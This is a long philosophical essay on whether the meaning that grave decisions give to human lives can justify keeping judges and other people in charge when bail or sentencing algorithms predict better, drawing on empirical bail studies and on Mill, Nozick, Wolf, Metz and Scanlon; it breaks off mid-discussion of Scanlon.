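# Does the value of a meaningful human life justify keeping people in charge of high-stakes decisions?

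## The question and the argument to be tested

Courts, hospitals and armies use software that predicts, ranks and recommends, and some of it predicts better than the people it advises. Most of these institutions still leave the final decision to a person. The usual defences of that practice appeal to safety or accountability. A less familiar defence is that making grave decisions is part of what makes a human life meaningful, so a society that hands them to machines gives up something of value even if the machines decide well. The question is whether this defence can justify limits on automation.

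A judge setting bail must decide whether to release an arrested man on his promise to return for trial or to demand money. If he can't pay, he waits in jail. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Policy Digest Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, she has to use his criminal history and the alleged offence to estimate whether he will turn up for trial (his "flight risk") and whether he will commit a crime before it. Suppose that a system makes the same two estimates from the court's records, and has been right more often than she has over several thousand cases. She has information that the system lacks, such as signs of the defendant's remorse, but his demeanour may also mislead her, and tiredness may affect her judgment.

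Research on real courts makes the supposition plausible. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model on past bail cases and simulated what would have happened had judges followed it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) summarize the results in *Man and Machine*, a review of the evidence on algorithms in criminal courts. Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk, and they gave too much weight to the current charge. Following the model would have cut crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. Bail suits this comparison because the law allowed these judges to consider only flight and rearrest, not retribution or deterrence.

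If the court adopts the system, fewer people will be jailed needlessly, but the judge will lose what may be the most serious part of her work. The judge is the decider, and the defendant is the person decided about. Bail is a high-stakes, or consequential, decision, meaning one that seriously affects someone's life, health, liberty or rights, or the course of a society. Other examples are sentencing, medical triage (deciding which patients get care first) and going to war.

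### Degrees of human involvement

Several arrangements are possible between a judge who ignores all software and a court without judges, and an argument for one of them may not support another.

| Degree | At the bail hearing | If the judge does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding with advice | The judge reads the system's estimate and makes up her own mind | No decision takes effect |
| Approving | The system proposes release or cash bail, and she signs or refuses | No decision takes effect |
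| Holding a veto | The system decides, and she can stop a decision that she thinks wrong | The system's decision stands |
| Only setting the rules | Judges or legislators fix in advance how much risk is too much, and nobody looks at single cases | The system's decision stands |

A human is "in the loop" when a decision involving an automated system takes effect only after a person has made or approved it, as in the top two rows. Military writers say a human is "on the loop" when the person supervises and can intervene, as with the veto. A loop requirement forbids full automation of a kind of decision and requires a human decider. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) proposes matching the degree of human control to the risk. Software would handle routine tasks such as data entry alone, propose decisions under supervision where the risk is moderate, and play only a supporting role where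 lives are at stake.

A judge who only takes advice from an algorithm may still have handed over part of the decision. If it forecasts that a defendant has a 20% chance of missing his court date, she still has to decide what to do about that risk. A recommendation to release him already includes that choice, because it maps the prediction to an action, as the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* explained. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without such recommendations and found that lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. This fits the idea that a recommendation shields the judge from blame, since she can point to the system if the defendant absconds.

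### Meaning in a life and the purpose of humankind

"Meaning" has two easily confused senses here. Nyholm and Rüther (2023), in *Meaning in Life in AI Ethics*, explained that philosophers use meaning *in* life to refer to something good for its own sake, which a life can have to a greater or lesser degree. It differs from happiness, since a contented life may have little of it, and from moral rightness, since a person can do no wrong and still lead a rather empty life. Standard examples include bringing up children wisely, advancing science and making works of art. The meaning *of* life is an end that someone ascribes to humanity or the universe as a whole, such as a purpose given by God.

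Whether individual lives have meaning and whether humankind has a purpose are separate questions. A bail judge may find meaning in her work even if humankind has no purpose, and someone can think that humankind ought to steer its own course without thinking that this improves any particular person's life. The difference matters most for decisions that very few people ever make, such as whether a country goes to war. A rule that keeps a human in charge of that decision protects the meaning of very few lives, at least through the act of deciding. People who want such a rule for the sake of meaning are probably thinking of the nation or the species, and that position needs a separate defence. The argument here concerns individual lives.

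### The meaning argument

Nyholm and Rüther supplied half of it. AI takes over tasks for which people used to need their own intelligence. If some of those tasks are meaningful, people who hand them over give away something that made their lives meaningful, and unless they can do other meaningful things instead, a "meaningfulness gap" opens. The term copies "responsibility gap", an older name for what happens when a machine that cannot bear responsibility takes over a task from a person who could. A gap of this kind is a loss, but a loss does not yet justify a rule against automation. That takes two further premises, and the full argument then runs:

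1. Making consequential decisions gives human lives meaning.
2. Automation removes that meaning, and nothing adequate replaces it.
3. The loss is grave enough to justify limits on automation, even where others bear a cost.
4. A loop requirement preserves the meaning.

If all four are true, meaning justifies a loop requirement for at least some consequential decisions. If any one is false, the argument fails, though its conclusion might still be right for other reasons.

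Whether making high-stakes decisions gives lives meaning depends partly on what meaning is and partly on whose lives are in question, which the first premise leaves open. A court has a handful of judges and thousands of defendants. On a narrow reading, only the judges gain meaning. This is plausible, but their gain counts for little against a defendant's months in jail. On a wider reading, everyone gains from living in a society that people run, including those who never make such decisions. This would count for far more, but a defender of the argument would then have to explain how a judge's decisions add meaning to a stranger's life.

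The argument assumes that nothing adequate replaces the lost meaning. Nyholm and Rüther left this open with an "unless", and they also described the opposite possibility. A machine that takes over dull or burdensome tasks can free time for better ones, which makes it a "meaning-booster". A judge without a bail list might spend her mornings on trials, or with her children. The premise holds only if what she does instead is worth considerably less to her life than what she gave up.

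The third premise moves from what is valuable to what some people may impose on others. Finding meaning in an activity does not ordinarily entitle someone to do it when doing so leaves others worse off. A surgeon who lives for her work has no claim to operate on a patient if a colleague would do it more safely. Defenders of the premise have to explain why judges differ from the surgeon, or why the loss of meaning is so large or so widely shared that the comparison is misleading.

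The last premise is about whether keeping people in charge would preserve meaning in their lives. Nyholm and Rüther imagined an office worker of the near future who mostly monitors machines and agrees to what recommender systems suggest, in a job that exists because a human has to take responsibility for the result. That worker would satisfy a rule requiring a human in the loop, but Nyholm and Rüther doubted that a life made up of such days is meaningful. Such a rule could therefore keep a person in the loop without preserving the meaning it was supposed to protect.

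### Four other reasons for keeping a person involved

Most defences of human involvement are not about the decider's life. They often support the same laws as the meaning argument, so it is easy to mistake the strength of one argument for the strength of another. The word "meaningful" adds to the confusion because it also has a sense unrelated to meaning in life. Liu and Xu wrote about "meaningful human control", a phrase from debates on autonomous weapons. In that phrase, "meaningful" means effective: a person understands what the system is doing, can step in, and answers for the outcome.

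The most common reason for keeping people in charge is to prevent errors. Software can fail because of skewed data or a situation its designers did not foresee, and a person may notice. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Would you hand over a moral decision to a machine?* adds that human mistakes are limited, whereas a machine that is right 99.99% of the time may be wildly wrong in the remaining cases. Its example is a pair of simple pricing programs that bid a book about flies up to $23 million. On this view, the judge should stay for as long as she catches more mistakes than she adds, whether or not the work makes her life more meaningful.

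A second reason to keep people in charge is accountability. Imai (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, observed that people still make many consequential decisions even where their choices are less than optimal, and suggested that we may want to hold "someone, rather than something, accountable". But a judge who finds her work tedious can answer for it as well as one who finds it fulfilling. The official who chose an AI system could perhaps answer for its decisions too.

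Political legitimacy concerns who has the right to exercise power over others. Some American bail judges stand in partisan elections, and voters can remove them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that just before an election, judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but returned to their earlier behavior soon after. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Voters evidently have some influence over these judges, even if it did not improve their decisions. A legislature that voted on how much risk is too much could also give an automated court some legitimacy, even with no judge at the hearing. That vote would not support the meaning argument unless setting rules is as meaningful as judging cases.

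Finally, courts may owe it to a defendant to have another human being consider his case. This duty would exist for the defendant's benefit, so he could presumably waive it and ask for a machine to decide. If the rule instead exists for the sake of meaning in the judge's life, the defendant's waiver should make no difference. A defendant who learned that he had to accept a worse decision for that reason might well object.

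### The better-machine assumption

The better-machine assumption stipulates that the machine decides at least as accurately and fairly as people do. This makes it possible to test what meaning can justify by itself. Without the assumption, the judge might predict better than the system. The court should then keep her for the defendants' sake, and nobody could tell whether the meaning of her work added anything to the case for keeping her.

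Rosa Brooks, a law professor and former Pentagon official, described the resulting problem at a conference in 2013, in remarks that the Oxford Uehiro Centre quoted. She said that people have a dreadful record of deciding who should live and who should die, and that computers may turn out to be much better at it. The real question, she said, would then be whether we may refuse to let them decide. "At least as accurately" also covers the easier case in which judge and machine are equally good. Keeping the judge would not make decisions about defendants any less accurate, so even a modest gain in meaning might justify it. The case is harder when the machine is strictly better, because keeping the judge means that some people will go to jail, or become victims of crime, who otherwise would not have.

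"Better" itself needs a standard. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, scored bail decisions with the formula

R = FN + ℓ × FP

where FN is the share of all cases in which the court releases someone who then commits a crime, FP is the share in which it demands cash from someone who would have committed none, and ℓ states how bad the needless demand for cash is compared with the mistaken release. A lower R is better. Say that a judge makes each error in 10% of cases, and that a machine makes 6% mistaken releases and 15% needless cash demands. With ℓ = 1 the judge wins, by 0.20 to 0.21. With ℓ = 0.5 the machine wins, by 0.135 to 0.15. No data can settle the right value of ℓ. Fairness raises the same difficulty: Dyevre and Shahvaroughi noted that, unless two groups reoffend at the same rate, no model can satisfy every accepted measure of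 fairness at once. Anyone who grants the better-machine assumption therefore grants that people have already chosen the standard, and so that they keep at least the lowest degree of involvement, setting the rules.

The assumption is stipulated and may be false of any given court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi judged the evidence mixed. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, supports the assumption. It examines what happens when bail judges override an algorithm. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than chance. The other 10 per cent, about six of the 62 judges in the sample, beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Because that group is so small, the finding is better evidence that most judges err than that a gifted minority exists.

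The assumption failed in Dane County, Wisconsin, where Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests from a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring tool based on age and criminal history. Deciding alone, the tool would have required cash bail needlessly more often than the judge did, and so would Llama 3, an open language model given the same information. The judge did better than the scoring tool when ℓ was 1.78 or more, and at the lower values tested the data did not show which was better. The data were interim, covering about 40% of the cases enrolled, and the human decisions all came from one judge, as the Harvard Gazette (2024) reported. The study also tested a simple scoring tool and a language model now several generations old, so it is weak evidence about what a system built for the task in 2026 could do.

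Bail is one of the few consequential decisions for which anyone can run such a test, because we can observe whether a released defendant returns to court. Even then, nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so Kleinberg and colleagues had to work around this by comparing strict and lenient judges who were randomly assigned cases. Decisions about the right amount of damages or the correct reading of a statute have no comparable outcome to check a prediction against. Decisions to go to war also lack a supply of similar cases, so anyone who assumes a machine would make them better does so without evidence.

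## What makes a life meaningful, and whether making decisions is part of it

Whether the first premise of the meaning argument is true depends on what gives a life meaning, and philosophers disagree about that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007, revised June 2026) describes the main positions. Some philosophers think meaning depends on God or a soul. The rest mostly disagree about whether a person's own attitudes are enough to make her life meaningful, or whether some activities are worthwhile regardless of what anyone thinks of them.

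One hypothetical case can test all these theories. A judge has sentenced offenders for twenty-five years. A machine now does this better by the standard the legislature has chosen, since fewer people serve needless years in prison and the rate of reoffending after release is no higher. She hands sentencing over to the machine and goes on presiding over trials. Does her life now have less meaning than if she had kept sentencing offenders herself?

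### Caring about the work

Taylor (1967), in *Good and Evil*, used the myth of Sisyphus to illustrate a meaningless existence. The gods condemned Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill for ever, and each time it rolls back down. Taylor then changed only Sisyphus's attitude, giving him an irrational but deep desire to push rocks. According to an Oxford University Press summary of the essay, Taylor thought that we would have to regard this Sisyphus as happy, and that a pointless life that interests us is far better than a life of meaningful tasks that bore us. Subjectivism is the view that a life's meaning depends on such attitudes.

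If subjectivism is right, whether the judge loses meaning depends on whether she wants to go on sentencing, not on how well the machine does it. But she could also regain that meaning with the machine still in place, by coming to care as much about her trials or her garden, just as a new desire improved Sisyphus's life without a new task. A subjectivist therefore has no special reason to prefer a law that keeps her sentencing to anything else that would absorb her equally.

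Harry Frankfurt held that a life is meaningful just to the extent that the person cares about or loves something. If a machine replaces a judge and is better than she was at giving offenders the sentences they deserve, a judge who cares about offenders getting those sentences can go on caring about that, and the change serves her aim. The change takes away what she cares about only if she cares about passing sentence herself.

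A person might also keep a task but no longer find it meaningful. Lee Sedol, a champion at the board game Go, lost four out of five games to the program AlphaGo in 2016. He was still free to play, but he later said that playing had lost its meaning for him, as Tubali recounted in *The hidden cost of letting AI make your life easier*. A judge who knows that a machine would sentence better may come to find her own sentences pointless, and a rule requiring her to keep passing them would not help.

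Subjectivists can explain why meaningful activities tend to absorb people, and why a meaningful life seems to be one in which a person is true to herself. Critics respond with examples such as a man who maintains 3,732 hairs on his head, or someone who collects a big ball of string. Some subjectivists accept that such projects can be meaningful. Accepting this would seriously weaken the meaning argument. If collecting string can give a life as much meaning as presiding over a sentencing hearing, consequential decisions have no special connection with meaning, and the first premise is reduced to the claim that some judges care about their work.

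Taylor later gave up this view. In Philosophy Now's *The Meaning of Life III*, he wrote that if Sisyphus enjoyed his labour, perhaps because of a drug, this would only show that he had become content with a meaningless existence. It would be different if the stones became part of something grand and beautiful instead of a heap of rubble. Taylor now thought that only creative lives are meaningful. A judge who applies a table of penalties to one burglary after another creates nothing in this sense, but one whose written reasons have helped shape her country's law perhaps does, and she would lose something by handing over her decisions.

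### Work that is worth caring about

Objectivists think that some activities are worthwhile in themselves and that people can be wrong about which ones. Thaddeus Metz holds that a life gains meaning when a person exercises her rational nature in exceptional ways, by directing her reason towards the fundamental conditions of human life, on which much else in it depends.

Sentencing seems to be a meaningful activity under Metz's theory. An experienced judge applies trained reason to personal liberty and public order, which are conditions of nearly everything else that people do. The theory therefore implies that her life would lose some meaning if she no longer decided sentences, even if the work bored her, because Metz thinks that identifying with a worthwhile activity adds to its meaning but is not necessary for it.

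How much she loses is less clear. Passing a sentence that any competent colleague would also have passed is not an exceptional exercise of reason. She could also direct reason towards liberty and order in other ways, such as looking for errors in the machine's sentences, or working out what punishment is for and persuading legislators to change the standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Einstein, Mandela and Picasso as examples of people whose lives seem notably meaningful. Only Mandela held high office, and one explanation of the meaning in his life is that he fought injustice. These examples do not refute the first premise, which allows for other sources of meaning, but they suggest that a life can be very meaningful without this one.

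Susan Wolf's theory combines the two positions. She writes that "meaning arises when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness," which means that a person has to love what she is doing, and it has to be worth loving. On this theory, a judge who finds sentencing a burden gets no meaning from it and would lose none by giving it up. Requiring a human in the loop could therefore protect meaning only for judges who love the work.

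Suppose the judge does love sentencing. Sentencing is worthwhile mostly because it does justice to offenders and victims, so her part in it is worth less once a machine does them more justice. Baking one's own bread, by contrast, remains worthwhile even if the bakery's is better, since only the baker and her guests have to eat it. If the judge loves justice, that love gives her a reason to hand sentencing over to the machine. She would still lose something, because on Wolf's theory, meaning requires engagement with what is valuable, and approving of good sentences from a distance is a weak form of engagement.

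### A purpose given by God

The most influential religious theory is that a person's life has meaning if and only if she fulfils a purpose that God has assigned to her. On this theory, a judge who hands sentencing over to a machine loses meaning if God meant her to pass sentence. If God meant her to see that offenders receive justice and mercy, she may serve that purpose better by stepping aside. Facts about courts or machines cannot settle which purpose God gave her. The theory therefore supports requiring a human in the loop only when combined with a particular religious teaching about who should judge, and people who do not share that teaching have no reason to accept the conclusion.

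Some philosophers argue that life can be meaningful only if God exists, because meaning requires objective values and these must come from God. Critics point to lives like Einstein's, which seem meaningful even if there is no God, and most recent defenders of this view make only the weaker claim that God would make a greater meaning possible. Kurt Baier objected in 1957 that a God who created people for a purpose would degrade them, because the source of meaning in their lives would not be up to them. Requiring people to stay in the loop for the sake of meaning is open to a similar objection. Legislators who keep judges sentencing so that the judges' lives will have meaning also assign them a purpose, although the objection is milder here because a judge can resign.

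Another religious view seems to support the first premise directly, but the choices it values are open to everyone. The theologian Swenson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote, "The moral spirit finds the meaning of life in choice." He meant the choice whether to do what one ought, and he contrasted choice with the accidents of circumstance. Being a judge is one of those accidents. The judge also faces moral choices as a parent and a neighbour, and her decision whether to give up sentencing is itself a moral choice.

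### Results or the quality of the action

For the judge, whether meaning comes from the results of her decisions or from how she makes them matters more than whether it depends on attitudes. Nyholm and Rüther distinguished consequentialist theories, which tie meaning to outcomes in meaningful areas of life, from theories that tie it to features of the action, such as the intention behind it. They placed Metz and Wolf in the second group. Peter Singer is a consequentialist about meaning. He holds that a life is meaningful because of the good it does, for instance by improving other people's lives.

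An invented example shows what this implies. Suppose that the judge passes 200 sentences a year and that her mistakes cost offenders ten needless years in prison, while the machine's would cost them four. If her contribution is the difference she makes, then

contribution = needless years without her − needless years with her = 4 − 10 = −6

The judge adds six needless years of prison time every year she continues sentencing. Handing sentencing over to the machine would prevent this, and she can take credit if the handover was her doing. She neither gains nor loses if the court would have installed the machine anyway.

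Before the machine existed, her contribution may well have been positive. A less able colleague in her place might have made mistakes that kept offenders in prison for fifteen needless years, five more than her own mistakes did. She can no longer make that contribution because the machine now exists, not because she chose to use it, so a rule that kept her in charge of sentencing could not restore it.

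A consequentialist could instead credit her with all the good her sentences do, whatever would have happened otherwise. Her life would then lose meaning if she handed sentencing over to the machine. But by the same reasoning, a lifeguard who pushes a stronger swimmer aside to reach a drowning child adds meaning to his life as long as the child survives. That is hard to believe, so a consequentialist theory probably has to compare her results with the machine's.

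Theories that base meaning on what a person does give more support to the first premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objectivists typically hold that meaning depends on exercising agency, normally by making choices, though deliberating may also count. But a few philosophers think that being loved, or even resting, can give a life meaning. If the majority is right, the judge's life does lose some meaning when a machine decides the sentences, because they are not her doing, however good they are.

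It is harder to show that the judge's loss comes from no longer making the decision. She could still hear every case and write out the sentence she would have passed, with full reasons, while the machine's sentence takes effect. She would deliberate as carefully as before and with the same intentions. If this work is as meaningful as her old work, her power to decide was not what made the old work meaningful. More likely, it would seem a charade to her, and the obvious explanation is that her deliberation no longer makes a difference to anyone. But if making a difference is what matters, it also matters whether the difference is for the better, and the machine's sentences are better. A defender of the premise has to say that settling a grave matter has a value of its own, distinct from thinking it through and from how well it turns out.

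### When deciding subtracts meaning

The judge's contribution in the example was negative, and some philosophers think that meaning can be negative too. Campbell and Nyholm (2015) called the polar opposite of meaning "anti-meaning" and sketched four theories of it, one for each of four leading theories of meaning. Anti-meaning reduces the meaning that the rest of a life has, whereas a meaningless afternoon just adds none. Gratuitous cruelty is a standard example. Nyholm and Rüther mentioned letting people suffer needlessly and treating them merely as a means to one's own pleasure, which are closer to the judge's case.

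A judge who insists on sentencing offenders herself, although she knows a machine would do it better, lets them serve needless years. If she does so because the work gives her life meaning, she also uses them for her own end, though a nobler one than pleasure. Nyholm argued in *Meaning and Anti-Meaning in Life and What Happens After We Die* that choices leading to avoidable deaths and suffering lose some of their meaning and may even become the opposite of meaningful. He was writing about harm to people who will live after us, which is much harder to foresee than the judge's harm to the man she sentences.

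Her reasons for deciding matter. The machine's arrival does not make her twenty-five years of honest work shameful, because before it existed, no one could pass sentence without making mistakes like hers. If she continues only because the law obliges her, she is not insisting on being the one who decides, so the needless years would not count against her under a theory based on intentions. They would under a theory based on results, and requiring a human in the loop would then reduce the meaning in her life, which is the opposite of the requirement's purpose.

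Subjectivists can resist this conclusion, since on their view a judge with a clear conscience presumably loses nothing. One can also doubt that meaning has a negative counterpart. Nyholm and Campbell, in *Meaning and Anti-Meaning in Life*, discussed whether there are good reasons to adopt such an unfamiliar concept. Even without it, a results-based theory gives the judge no credit for sentences that are worse than the machine's, which is enough to defeat the first premise on that theory.

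Giving up the work of making decisions may add meaning to a life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that volunteering to be bored so that many others will not be might be a meaningful sacrifice. A judge who gives up the best part of her work so that fewer people go to prison needlessly does something similar. But this is a single act, and it may not make up for the many years she could have spent doing work she loved.

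### How AI could add meaning

The meaningfulness gap is the first of five arguments that Nyholm and Rüther gave for connecting AI with meaning in life. The second, that AI can free people's time for better things, holds only if AI takes over the less meaningful activities and leaves the more meaningful ones to people. Software that prepared the judge's routine paperwork would meet this condition more clearly than software that passed sentence.

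Their third argument is that AI can help people achieve more. If the judge alone gave fair sentences to two hundred people a year, and she and the machine together give them to ten thousand, she takes part in something larger than before. A stronger version treats the technology as an extension of her own mind or agency, so that the machine's sentences are partly hers. This is plausible if she helped set the standard it applies and corrects its mistakes, but much less so if the court bought the system from a supplier and only gave her access to it.

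The other two arguments concern relationships. Friendships with social robots or chatbots might be a new source of meaning if these machines could be persons of a kind. But if they only seem to be persons, people may give them time that could have gone to more meaningful relationships with humans and animals. Neither possibility has much to do with sentencing, though a judge who discusses hard cases with a machine may discuss fewer of them with her colleagues.

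AI therefore adds meaning on three of the five arguments and removes it on two. Nyholm told Tubali that whether AI is good or bad for meaning depends on which tasks people hand over and what is left for them to do. He also thinks generative AI is already taking over meaningful activities without anything equivalent to replace them.

More control does not obviously make a life more meaningful either. John Danaher has argued that greater powers let people do more good and so make their lives more meaningful, whereas Michael Sandel and other critics of human enhancement think part of life's meaning comes from things we cannot control and should accept as they are. Both positions raise a problem for the first premise. If control matters because of the good it does, the judge should hand sentencing over to whatever does more good. If some meaning comes from accepting what we cannot control, losing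 control over sentences does not necessarily make the judge's life less meaningful.

Nyholm and Rüther left open whether acting on one's own moral values is less meaningful when an AI has worked out how to do so. A judge who believes in mercy and follows software's advice about which offenders would benefit from it still makes the decision and acts on her own values. But she no longer has to work out for herself what mercy requires, and someone who values moral insight may think that was the best part of the work.

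### The judge's meaningfulness gap

Rüther returned to the idea in *The Meaningfulness Gap in AI Ethics*, a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog. One of his conditions for a gap is that the task confers meaning. This is the first premise of the meaning argument applied to a particular task, so using the gap as evidence for the premise would be circular. But Rüther also proposed four steps for analysing a gap, which help to estimate what the judge would lose if the premise is true.

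He starts with the task, and distinguishes deliberating, doing and achieving. A judge does all three when she sentences an offender. She hears the offender and the victims and weighs what they say, pronounces and explains the sentence, and brings about a result. Even a machine that only proposes sentences takes over much of the deliberating and leaves her to pronounce the sentence, which may be the least meaningful part.

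The second step is to specify the loss. A subjectivist would ask whether a judge has lost a sense of purpose, her autonomy or her emotional engagement. An objectivist would ask whether she contributes less to something valuable. Danaher and Nyholm use the term "achievement gap" for one such loss, in which people can no longer claim a result as their own. A judge may suffer one of these losses without the others, for example if she feels useless while helping to run a much fairer court.

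The next consideration is scope, which includes whether the machine replaces the person entirely or leaves her a veto, how many people the change affects and how long it lasts. A veto leaves the judge some part in each decision, though perhaps a small one if she seldom has reason to use it. There are few judges. How long the change lasts is harder to assess, because the loss may differ from one generation to the next.

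Scripter (2026) explains why in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, a reply to philosophers who think that people who lose their jobs to AI can find as much meaning in families, hobbies or civic life. He argued that they ignore how meaning builds up over a person's history. Someone whose identity and projects have grown around her work may be unable to make use of an alternative that is good in principle. Scripter was writing about unemployment, and the judge keeps her job, but his point explains why her twenty-five years matter. A law student who never expects to sentence anyone has no such history to lose. If this is the main source of the loss, it supports a gradual handover that lets serving judges finish their careers, rather than a permanent ban. An objectivist could reply that the law student also loses a chance of meaning, even if she never misses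 it.

The last step is to assess how severe the loss is, which includes weighing it against well-being, safety and justice. Knell and Rüther (2024) argued in *Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work* that a life without any paid work would lose specific sources of meaning but could still be meaningful enough in other ways. The judge loses only one task, so her life should still be well above the level that counts as meaningful enough. But many philosophers think that the shape of a life affects its meaning, and that a life is more meaningful if its meaningful parts continue to the end than if they stop early. Becoming superfluous at what she did best is a poor end to a career, unless she sees it as a step she took for the offenders' sake.

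Rüther warned against treating every automated task as a catastrophe, and against assuming that efficiency always outweighs meaning. If the judge loved her work, her loss can be real and lasting. But she loses one source of meaning among several, and a few such losses seem too small to outweigh six years of needless imprisonment every year.

### What the first premise needs

Even if work can be meaningful and meaning usually involves making choices, the first premise holds only if three further things are true. Deciding must add meaning that deliberating, advising and setting standards do not, or the judge could give up the decision and keep the meaning. The seriousness of the decision must contribute to that added meaning, or she could find the same meaning in a game. And the added meaning must remain even when she knows that a machine would decide better.

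Subjectivism gives no special weight to how serious a decision is, and results-based theories favour letting the machine decide. The purpose theory could meet every condition, but only for people who believe that God wants human beings to judge. The most promising case for keeping people in charge combines a theory like Metz's or Wolf's, on which it matters what a person does and whether it is worth doing, with the claim that making a choice has value apart from its result.

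Even then, when more depends on a decision, there may be more meaning in making it well, but there is also more harm in making it worse than the machine would have. People can keep playing Go after a program has beaten the champion, and nobody else suffers if they play badly. But a judge's mistakes harm offenders, so the value of her making the decision herself would have to outweigh the time they wrongly spend in prison.

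## Whether choosing has value apart from the result

Suppose the judge loves sentencing and sentencing is worth loving, but a machine still passes better sentences. Any case for keeping her then has to rest on the value of choosing itself. Several philosophers have argued that choosing has this value, and economists have measured how much people will pay to keep control of a decision. But most of this work is about people choosing for themselves, not for someone else as a judge does.

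### Mill's automatons

John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty*, imagined an automated court in 1859. The third chapter defends individuality, which for Mill meant living by one's own judgment and character rather than by custom. He asks the reader to suppose that machines in human form could build houses, grow corn, fight battles, try "causes" (lawsuits) and even say prayers. It would be a considerable loss, he says, to exchange for these automatons even the men and women of his own day, whom he thought poor specimens of what people could become. His argument has five steps:

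1. A person who chooses his own plan of life has to observe, foresee, gather materials, discriminate, decide and then keep to his decision. A person who lets the world choose for him only needs to imitate.
2. People have and use these abilities in proportion to how much of their conduct they decide for themselves.
3. Others might guide a person along a good path without his using any of these abilities, so a good path is not all that he gains by choosing.
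4. What a person is like matters, as well as what he does.
5. A person who lets others choose for him therefore loses something of value, even if his life goes just as smoothly.

The second step is partly a claim about psychology, and people plausibly do lose abilities they don't use. A judge who stopped sentencing would probably become worse at it. But she would keep her general judgment if she went on using it at trials and at home. Sentencing is a small part of all she decides, though it may take up much of her working life.

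Mill's automaton example proves less than it seems to. He imagined machines replacing people altogether, and anyone who thinks human beings are worth more than what they produce will agree that this would be a loss. But when a court automates sentencing, the judge is still there. To show that she is worse off, Mill would have to rely on his claim that people's abilities improve only with use.

Levine's *Victorians warn us about AI* applies the passage to present-day software. Levine takes Mill to mean that the point of life is to develop one's own capacities, not to achieve practical ends, and that a life in which other minds or machines handle the important matters has no value. Mill's own claim is weaker. He wrote that it matters "not only what men do", which allows that what they do matters a great deal, and he called the loss considerable, not total. If Mill was right, a large enough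 improvement in sentencing could outweigh some loss to the judge's development.

Levine worries mainly about AI tools that guide people through their own lives, and Mill's argument is also about a person's own plan of life. Mill opens the chapter by saying that people should be free to act on their opinions "at their own risk and peril", a proviso he calls indispensable. In the fourth chapter he adds that society has jurisdiction over conduct as soon as it harms the interests of others. When a judge passes sentence, the offender bears the risk. Mill includes trying legal cases among the automatons' jobs, but nothing in his defence of liberty gives anyone a right to try cases.

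Mill's claim that deciding develops people applies to judges. Predicting what will become of a burglar takes observation, foresight and self-control, perhaps more than choosing a career does. Mill also claims that people should be left free to decide, but that claim does not extend to judges, and the meaning argument needs something like it because it concludes with a rule about who decides. The first claim also applies to the offender. A man in prison decides very little for himself, so if deciding develops people, each needless month there stunts him more than losing one task stunts the judge. Mill did apply the argument to whole peoples when he denied that even a wise and good despot would be good for them, but he was writing about a people running its own affairs.

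### Nozick's machines

Mill did not separate the value of doing something from the value of its really happening. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick described imaginary machines that help to separate them. One of these, the experience machine, would give a person any experience she wanted, such as writing a great novel, while she floated in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. While in the tank, she would believe that it was all really happening. Nozick expected people to refuse to use the machine. He concluded that they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside, and that they want to do certain things, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in contact with reality.

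The court could give the judge a perfect simulation in which she goes on sentencing, while the machine sentences the real offenders. If Nozick is right, the simulation would not make up for what she has lost, which is a problem for anyone who thinks meaning is only a feeling of purpose. But an automated court takes away only the doing, while Nozick's experience machine also takes away the results and the other people, so a refusal to plug in does not show which of the three matters.

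It is also not entirely clear why people refuse to plug in. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave. Many preferred to stay, which suggests that people are reluctant to plug in partly because they are attached to the life they already have. A judge could be reluctant to hand over sentencing for the same reason, in which case new judges would not share that reluctance.

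Nozick's result machine is closer to the automated court. It produces in the world any result that a person would have produced herself. Since the results are the same whether or not she uses it, a reason to refuse the machine must lie in the value of bringing them about oneself. Nozick found it disturbing that such machines would live our lives for us.

The strength of that reason depends on the activity. A result machine that set a mountaineer down on the summit would give her almost nothing she wanted, because people climb mountains largely for the sake of climbing them. But vaccine research is for the patients. If a researcher could get a malaria vaccine ten years sooner by pressing a button, but declined because she wanted to find it herself, we would think she had forgotten what the vaccine was for. Sentencing is much more like vaccine research, even if a judge also enjoys using her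 skill.

Nozick's result machine produces only the results that its user would have produced, so the example supports keeping the judge when she and the machine are equally good. It doesn't establish how much worse a result anyone should accept in order to have produced it themselves when the machine is better. The result machine also takes over a whole life, rather than a single task like the court's machine.

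### Three reasons for wanting a choice

T. M. Scanlon gave a more exact account of why choices matter to the people who have them. *The Significance of Choice*, his Oxford lectures from the 1980s, starts from the idea that it is often good for a person if what happens depends on how she responds to a set of alternatives. Scanlon described three kinds of reason for this, but he did not claim that the list was complete or that the kinds never overlap.

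The simplest value of choosing is instrumental. A diner wants to choose her own dinner because she is then likely to get something she likes. This value depends on the conditions and the alternatives. She may order badly if she is drunk, and at a restaurant with an unfamiliar cuisine she may eat better if a friend who knows the food orders for her.

A choice has representative value when it matters that the outcome reflects the person who chose it. (Scanlon called this "demonstrative" value in the lectures and later renamed it.) For example, he wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, even though she would get something she liked better if she picked it, because the present will then reflect his feelings about her and the thought he gave to the occasion. He would also rather choose his own furniture than leave it to a decorator with better taste, and he feels this even more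 strongly about choosing his career and how to live.

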